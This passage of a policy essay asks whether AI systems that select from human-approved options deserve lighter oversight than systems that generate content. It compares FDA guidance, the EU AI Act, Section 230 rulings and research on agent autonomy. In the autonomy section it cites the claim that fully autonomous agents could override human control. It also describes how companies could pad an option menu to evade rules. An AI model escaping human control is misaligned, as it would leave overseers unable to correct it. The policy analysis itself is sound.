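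The line therefore depended on how many options reached the doctor, not on where they came from. A doctor shown five antibiotics has to select one, but software that shows only one has already made the selection. A program that picked one drug from a hospital's approved list could count as a device, while a program that generated five suggestions might not, provided it met the other conditions. Utah's exemption for scripted output, by contrast, does depend on where the output comes from.

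Critics objected that the rule forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the rule seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) argues that even advice to do nothing counted as a specific recommendation, and that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good.

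Extra options could do harm. Suppose the software's first choice is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a longer list leads doctors to choose something else in 10 of the 100. If they reject the first choice at random, they will on average reject 9.5 right answers and 0.5 wrong ones. The list helps only if doctors reject the first choice mostly when it is wrong. That requires information the software lacks, such as a patient's remark that the recommended drug gave her a rash last year.

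A list may not prevent automation bias. The FDA accepts lists in order of priority, so software can put its top-ranked option above four implausible alternatives. Evidence on search rankings suggests that many people will follow the order. A single recommendation with clear reasons and a warning about its weak points might make a doctor think harder.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA changed its policy without asking for public comment. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the condition about recommendations, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives pairs of examples in which a small change brings the software back under device oversight.

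| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | Device oversight continues |
|---|---|
| Recommends one approved antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection |
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
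| Recommends one course of care for a patient with chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

The two antibiotic programs could have the same menu of drugs, but only one analyses a kind of data that the law singles out. The other pairs differ in how urgent the decision is, which matters because a doctor with a few minutes to act has less chance to question the software. These distinctions are more clearly connected to whether a doctor can catch a mistake than the number of options on the screen is.

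The word "appropriate" also causes difficulties. If two antibiotics would both work and the software names only the cheaper one, the policy doesn't cover the software, because more than one option is appropriate. Yet a doctor who follows the advice will still give a good treatment. Danzis and Dworkin note that the guidance doesn't define how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. That may be the question the software is supposed to answer.

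Gonzalez and Newberger add that nobody knows how far ahead a forecast must reach to avoid review. A forecast for the next 24 hours needs review, but the guidance sets no rule for a week or a month. The FDA can also withdraw its leniency without a change in the law, so a company whose product gives a single answer might later have to make it list several.

### Ranking people and ranking posts

The EU's AI Act also applies some of its heaviest duties to systems that may only sort. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that companies use "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". It also covers many systems that decide university admissions, assess creditworthiness or set the priority of emergency calls. A hiring system may have only two outputs, "interview" and "reject", and neither is objectionable in itself, but an applicant can be harmed by getting the wrong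 one.

Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. The Act applies these requirements whether or not the software writes anything, because such decisions can affect careers and livelihoods and can repeat past discrimination.

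These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. New image generators must already mark their pictures as AI-generated, but the Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to software that rejects job applicants.

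The Act makes an exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't significantly affect the decision. Software that sorts applications by order of arrival would probably qualify. Software that writes a one-paragraph summary of each applicant is harder to classify. It doesn't rank or reject anyone, but a recruiter who sees "frequent job changes" in a summary may stop reading the application. However, the exception never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work or behaviour. Software that summarises applicants would therefore probably count as high-risk, as would software that gives them a numerical score.

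The EU's Digital Services Act covers the ranking of posts. Online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and explain how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. At least once a year, they must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public health and minors. The reason given in the Act is that recommender systems strongly affect what people can find and can amplify some messages over others, which comes close to contradicting premise 4.

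Disclosing a parameter is useful only if people understand its effect. A platform could truthfully tell users that replies count for more than likes without mentioning that this tends to move insults up the feed. The yearly assessment is the stronger duty because it concerns the results of ranking.

The Digital Services Act may be a poor fit for a feed of machine-made clips. It defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes information at its users' request. A feed where users write the prompts and share the clips is probably a platform. If the company's own model makes every clip without user input, the feed arguably isn't one, although its ranking could have the same effects as a platform's.

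### Who provided the words

In the United States, whether people can sue a company over content may depend on whether the company selected or generated it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the website. The protection doesn't cover information that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

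In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether recommendations have the same protection. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in November 2015. Her family argued that YouTube, which Google owns, had helped the group by recommending its videos. Google had made the recommendation system but not the videos.

At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch contrasted AI writing poetry with picking and choosing content. He took those verbs from Section 230, where the phrase "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" describes tools an online service may provide. He reasoned that a service can do all of these things and still be handling other people's information, but that a poem its AI writes may be the service's own.

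In May 2023 the Court declined to rule on Section 230. It had decided in a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar facts didn't amount to aiding terrorism, so the family's complaint appeared to fail whether or not Google had immunity. Gorsuch made his remark during oral argument, so it binds no court.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of people choking themselves until they passed out. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that had treated a platform's choices about what to show as expression.

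The Fourth Circuit, which covers states from Maryland to South Carolina, reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor murdered in a Charleston church alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the killer. The court held that arranging and ranking other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims. Whether a family can sue over a recommendation may therefore depend on where it files.

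Courts have decided less about chatbots. By September 2026, NPR had found at least 75 lawsuits alleging harm from chatbots, many involving children. In one of the best known, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters. The company's main defence was free speech rather than Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The family settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the case.

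Retrieval may produce the hardest cases. Suppose a local newspaper's website wrongly reports that the police have accused a dentist of fraud. A search tool that quotes the sentence is passing on information from another provider and probably has immunity. If a chatbot rewrites it as "the dentist was convicted of fraud", the company behind the chatbot looks at least partly responsible for creating the claim, because the source never mentioned a conviction. If the chatbot only changes "accused" to "suspected", the allegation is hardly new, and it's much less clear what a court should do.

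### Authorship and risk

Authorship matters under Section 230 because the law is meant to decide who can be liable for words that someone else supplied. Oversight is meant to find and prevent harm. There is little reason to inspect a chatbot that writes a birthday poem for someone's grandmother, although it is the source of every line. If a feed shows a 12-year-old one crash diet after another, there is a strong reason to inspect how it chose the videos, even though it may not have written a word.

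Producing a false statement isn't enough to establish liability for it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. Although ChatGPT had produced the words, the court still had to consider how a reader would understand them and what precautions OpenAI had taken. It found, among other things, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim and that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault.

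Authorship affects oversight indirectly, because a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose changing a recommender would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm to users. A company liable for that harm would save money by making the change, while a company with immunity would save $1 million by not making it, though concern for its reputation or its users might lead it to make the change anyway.

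A legal rule that protects recommenders from liability is no reason to exempt them from oversight, although people might draw that conclusion from Gorsuch's remark. If selecting other people's content brings immunity, private lawsuits do less to discourage harmful selection, and regulators have more reason to examine it. If generating content brings liability, lawsuits can discourage some harmful chatbot output, but they come after the harm and many injured people can't afford to sue.

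China's rules use both ideas. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalized recommendations and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction. Its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, add duties about training data and a rule about authorship that makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

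Providers of both recommendation and generative services must file details of their algorithms with the authorities if the services can influence public opinion or mobilize people. This test serves the government's interest in political control as well as users' safety, but it concerns what a service can do rather than who wrote its content. The two sets of rules overlap because the 2022 provisions include algorithms that generate or synthesize content among the recommendation technologies they cover. A Chinese company that both made and ranked the clips in a video feed would probably have to follow both.

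## Other grounds for setting oversight

China's filing rule sets oversight without regard to whether a system selects or generates, and regulators and researchers have proposed other ways to do this. Most would base oversight on what the system is for, how much it does by itself, or whether people could catch its mistakes in time.

### What the system is for

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators should generally look at a system's use and consequences rather than how it works, because rules based on technique go out of date, cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. They classify a model as predictive or generative by how engineers trained it, which isn't quite the distinction between selecting and generating. A language model that only picks from 200 approved replies would still be generative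 by their definition. But their objections apply to both distinctions.

One of their points does favour treating the two kinds differently. Testers can compare the outputs of a system built for a single task with known right answers. The first clinic could collect 1,000 old messages, have doctors choose the best reply to each, and count how often the software picks the same one. A general-purpose chatbot has no such set of right answers. This is a reason to rely more on testing for the first clinic's software, though the clinic still has to do the testing.

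The EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems by use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system's intended purpose as a general principle of classification. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a company can't avoid high-risk status with a disclaimer or a narrow description. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a company can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer either, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

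Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If a company could avoid that status by having recruiters check every rejection, it would no longer have to show that those recruiters could understand the software and overrule it.

Purpose is a coarse guide, though. A program allowed to renew prescriptions only for an acne cream has the same purpose as one allowed to renew them for any drug. A general-purpose chatbot may write a birthday poem and then answer a question about chest pain. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act deals with this partly by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities instead.

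### How much the system does by itself

Many recent proposals for agents set oversight by degree of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by who controls what.

| Level | What people decide | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything the program does | Nothing about what the program does next |
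| Router | How each function works | When to use it |
| Tool call | What the program does | How to do it |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything, including what new code to write and run |

They argue that risk rises with each level and that nobody should build systems at the fifth and last, because a system free to write and run any code could override human control. The step from the fourth level to the fifth resembles the difference between selecting and generating, since people fix the functions at the fourth level and the system creates them at the fifth.

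The level is a poor measure of the stakes. Software that sends each job applicant to "interview" or "reject" is a router, the second-lowest level. A multi-step agent that renames holiday photos is two levels higher, but few people would want to watch it more closely than the hiring software.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define levels of autonomy by the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer only watches. Developers can put the same agent, with the same tools, at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does thousands of sums in the background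 with nobody checking. If those sums set the doses for a hospital's infusion pumps, errors could harm patients even though the agent has only one tool.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest that agents that merely carry out predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. But autonomy is one of four dimensions they use to describe agents. Another is efficacy, scored from 0 to 5, which combines an agent's power to change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. An agent with minor impact in the physical world scores 3, the same as one with intermediate impact that can act only through people.

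Even this scheme puts too much weight on how few actions an agent can take. It can rate an agent's impact as minor because the agent has "a limited suite of actions", but a controller that can only open or close a dam's floodgates could flood a village with either action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scores rough guides and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

Researchers haven't settled on one scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) brings together several, and new ones keep appearing. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation allows an agent to do, which may be much less than the agent can do. At the higher levels, people stop supervising each run and rely on policies they set beforehand, while the agent's actions become harder to reverse. This combination is worrying because long sequences of actions are the hardest to approve in advance.

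### What people can still catch

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, start from what supervision can achieve. They use *control* for measures that prevent failures, before or during operation. They use *oversight* more narrowly than usual, for governance and for work after the fact that finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Each method depends on certain conditions:

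- Programmed limits work if engineers can define what is allowed in every situation that matters, as they can for a fuel injection pump.
- A person watching can help if she understands the system and has time to step in before the harm occurs.
- Correction afterwards works if people can detect the failure and undo it, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

Putting the same software to a new use can remove these conditions. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, but this doesn't work if the passengers are children. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision already made provides only the appearance of oversight.

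They propose a simple measure for organisations that have nothing better, coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose a clinic's nurses read 10% of its messages after they are sent, spot 80% of the bad ones they read, and can correct half of those. The clinic then corrects 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of its bad messages. Hiring twice as many nurses to read messages would raise this to 8%. So would reading the same 10% before they are sent, because the nurses could then stop every bad message they spot.

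IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how the software company Dayos used both stakes and feasibility to set oversight for an agent handling its IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

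This scheme is sensible, but it depends on judging correctly which actions are reversible. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access in a minute, but an impostor will still know what was in the files he has read. The agent also asks the user to confirm its proposal, but an impostor will confirm it.

Feasibility alone can't determine the right amount of oversight either. If people can't supervise a dangerous system, they should restrict it or not use it. Manheim and Homewood accept that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible, and that some uses, such as a text adventure game, may need none.

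### Six properties

Each of these approaches catches something that the others miss. Together with the four premises, they suggest six questions to ask about any system:

1. Can people read every output in advance? This includes every combination of items and every way of filling a blank.
2. How far does an output's suitability depend on the case? An opening time is right for nearly everyone who asks, but a drug isn't.
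3. How many steps take effect before anyone reviews them? A plan that someone reads first counts as zero steps, however long it is.
4. How serious is the worst harm, and can anyone undo it?
5. What is the chooser optimised for, and how many people does it choose for? A slight bias matters more when it affects ten million people in the same direction.
6. Who may change the menu? The answer determines how long the other five answers stay true.

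Of the published schemes, IMDA's comes closest to this list. Its risk factors include the number of tools, whether an agent can change data or only read it, reversibility, and task complexity, and it gives separate advice on managing changes. It has no factor for what the agent is optimised for, though this omission matters less for password resets than for a video feed.

Turning the answers into a score out of six would be a mistake. An AI that renews listed prescriptions does well on four of the questions, but it does badly on the second and fourth, and those two are enough for it to kill someone.

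### Five systems compared

The table applies the six questions to five systems. It uses the select-or-generate rule as people usually apply it, with less oversight for any system that only picks from what people have made. The prescription column assumes that no doctor checks renewals beforehand.

| | Museum's scripted reply bot | AI renewing listed prescriptions | Video feed | Support agent with three fixed actions | Chatbot drafting an email for a user to read |
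|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable in advance? | Yes | Yes, the list of drugs | No | Yes, even every sequence | No |
| Depends on the case? | Slightly | Heavily | Partly, for example on age | Slightly | Heavily, but the user knows the case |
| Steps before review | One reply | One renewal, for up to 90 days | Hundreds of videos | Up to three | None |
| Worst harm | A wasted trip | Death | Small per video, possibly large in total | A few wasted minutes | A damaging email, if the user misses the problem |
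| Aim and scale | Fixed rules, one museum | Agreement with doctors, a whole state | Engagement, millions of viewers | Matching requests, one shop | Useful drafts, millions of users |
| Who changes the menu | Museum staff | The company and the state | Anyone who uploads | The shop's programmers | The model's supplier |
| Select-or-generate rule | Less oversight | Less oversight | Less oversight | Less oversight | More oversight |
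| Six properties | Less oversight | Much more, of each decision | More, of the pattern of choices | Less oversight | Less, if the user really reads |

The two approaches disagree about the prescription AI because the rule covers only the list, which can't show whether this patient has started taking ibuprofen. The extra effort should go into checking individual renewals and the facts the AI collects before it decides.

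The rule gives the video feed light oversight because people made the videos. A stricter version would require a closed menu, which the feed doesn't have. If the company hired enough staff to approve every video, the feed would meet that requirement too. But its pattern of choices could still do harm, so someone would have to review what viewers see over a whole evening.

The rule is too strict about the email, because a second reviewer would usually add little. The chatbot writes new sentences, but none of them takes effect until the user presses "send", and the user has information the chatbot lacks, such as whether the recipient has just lost her job.

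This depends on the user reading the draft. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the drafts are good. Review time is more informative, because at 240 words a minute a 300-word email takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who sends it after two seconds hasn't read it.

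The user's reading also doesn't protect other people from the user. Someone who asks for a fraudulent email will check it carefully and send it, so the chatbot's supplier still needs to watch for misuse, even if nobody has to check the ordinary drafts.

The approaches agree about the museum's bot and the support agent, but a small change could make them disagree. If the shop adds a fourth action that closes a customer's account, the worst harm goes from a few wasted minutes to a wrongly closed account. The programmer who adds it may not realise that the earlier decision about oversight depended on the agent being unable to close accounts.

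### The case for a simple line

Answering the six questions takes judgement, so two sensible people could fill in the table differently. Finding out whether a system writes anything new is usually much easier.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses this kind of trade-off in law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, a court decides afterwards what was too fast. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to follow or apply them, so a rule looks better the more often the same question comes up.

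Suppose a regulator would spend $2 million writing a rule about AI systems and $500 applying it to each one. A standard would cost $200,000 to write and $20,000 per system to apply. The rule would cost $1.8 million more to write but save $19,500 per system, so it would be cheaper overall if it were applied to at least 93 systems.

If the rule puts one system in ten in the wrong class, and each mistake costs $100,000, mistakes add an average of $10,000 per system. Assuming nobody applying the standard makes a mistake, the rule then needs 190 systems to come out ahead. If its mistakes cost more than $19,500 per system on average, it never does. Mistakes that relax oversight of prescriptions could easily cost that much.

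A simple line also lets a company know before it builds a product which duties will apply, and an auditor can often check compliance without seeing the product in use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a trial of rating agents' autonomy by inspecting their code. An auditor could likewise look for the part of a program that restricts its output to a list.

Kaplow also points out that choosing between rules and standards is different from choosing between simple and complex laws. A regulator who rejects the select-or-generate line can still write a rule, which might allow lighter oversight for systems with at most 1,000 approved items, at most two steps before review and no action that takes more than a day to undo. Such a rule would take more work to write and would still get some cases wrong, but companies could check in advance whether their systems met it.

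Wang and colleagues would accept basing oversight on the technology only as a last resort. Rules about use must be demonstrably impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. One of their examples is AI-generated sexual images of real people who haven't consented, where the risk comes from generation. A general rule that systems that select need less oversight doesn't meet these conditions, because rules about use are workable for prescriptions and hiring.

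### Padding the menu

A line that is easy to check can also be easy to get around. Wang and colleagues describe Aereo, an American company that streamed broadcast television to its customers. A court had earlier allowed a recording service that made a separate copy for each user, at that user's request. Aereo therefore gave every customer a tiny antenna and a separate copy of each programme, and argued that it wasn't retransmitting television as a cable company does. The Supreme Court disagreed because Aereo's service did the same job as a cable company's.

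A company with a chatbot could similarly have a language model write two million replies and pay ten people to click "approve" every two seconds. Each person would finish in about 111 hours, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. The company could then say that its software only chooses among human-approved options. Developers of medical software have already complained that a US rule pushed them to add artificial options to a list.

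A company could also have people approve 1,000 individual sentences and let the software combine any three into a reply, which would allow a billion combinations that nobody had read.

Regulators can make this harder by looking at how a system works in practice. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission's draft doesn't let providers escape their duties through contract terms that have no real effect on how people use a product. A rule about menus could similarly require records of who read each item and for how long. A reviewer who approved 1,800 replies in an hour plainly didn't think about each one. But each requirement adds cost, and a simple line was attractive mainly because it cost little.

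### A presumption that can be lost

A compromise is to presume that nobody has to review a closed-menu system's individual outputs before they take effect, unless someone shows a good reason to require it. The operator would first have to prove that the menu is closed, with records of the approvals and a program that blocks anything not on the list. Any change to the menu would need fresh approval.

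The presumption would fail if someone could show any of the following:

- An approved item could do serious harm in a case the system may realistically meet.
- The system can take longer sequences of actions than anyone has reviewed.
- A single wrong choice could do harm that is too severe or lasting to risk.

This approach gives reasonable results for the five systems. The museum's bot and the shop's support agent keep the presumption, while the prescription AI loses it once someone mentions ibuprofen. The video feed and the email chatbot don't qualify for it, but the chatbot's user already reviews every draft.

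The presumption could save a lot of staff time. If a service sends 10,000 messages a day, spending 30 seconds reading each one would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time staff. The presumption would also reward developers for restricting what their systems can do, and those restrictions make some attacks much harder.

One objection is that the presumption ignores what the chooser is optimised for. A search tool that ranks approved articles to favour one candidate might keep the presumption, because no single article is at fault. That is acceptable only because the presumption covers just the review of single outputs, which wouldn't have revealed the bias anyway. Someone still has to monitor the order of the results, and the closed menu doesn't justify monitoring it less.

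It also matters who decides how much oversight a system gets. The AI Act presumes that systems for certain uses are high-risk unless they fit an exception. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider can declare that its own system qualifies for the exception. A company that judges the menu of options its own system selects from has a reason to overlook awkward cases, so outsiders need access to the menu and a way to report those cases.

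The first clinic shows how easily a closed menu can lose the presumption. Sending its hay fever reply to the patient with the tight chest could kill her, so the presumption fails for the 200 replies as a whole. Having a nurse check the medical replies while the software sends the administrative ones by itself would still be risky. The patient asked whether her chest pain could wait until morning, and she could easily take the administrative reply "We open at nine" to mean yes.

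The clinic would do better to limit the cases the software handles as well as the replies it can give. It could use the software only on a page for changing appointments, with a filter that sends a nurse every message mentioning a symptom. Some patients will describe symptoms in words the filter doesn't recognise, so the clinic would have to test it on real messages before relying on it.
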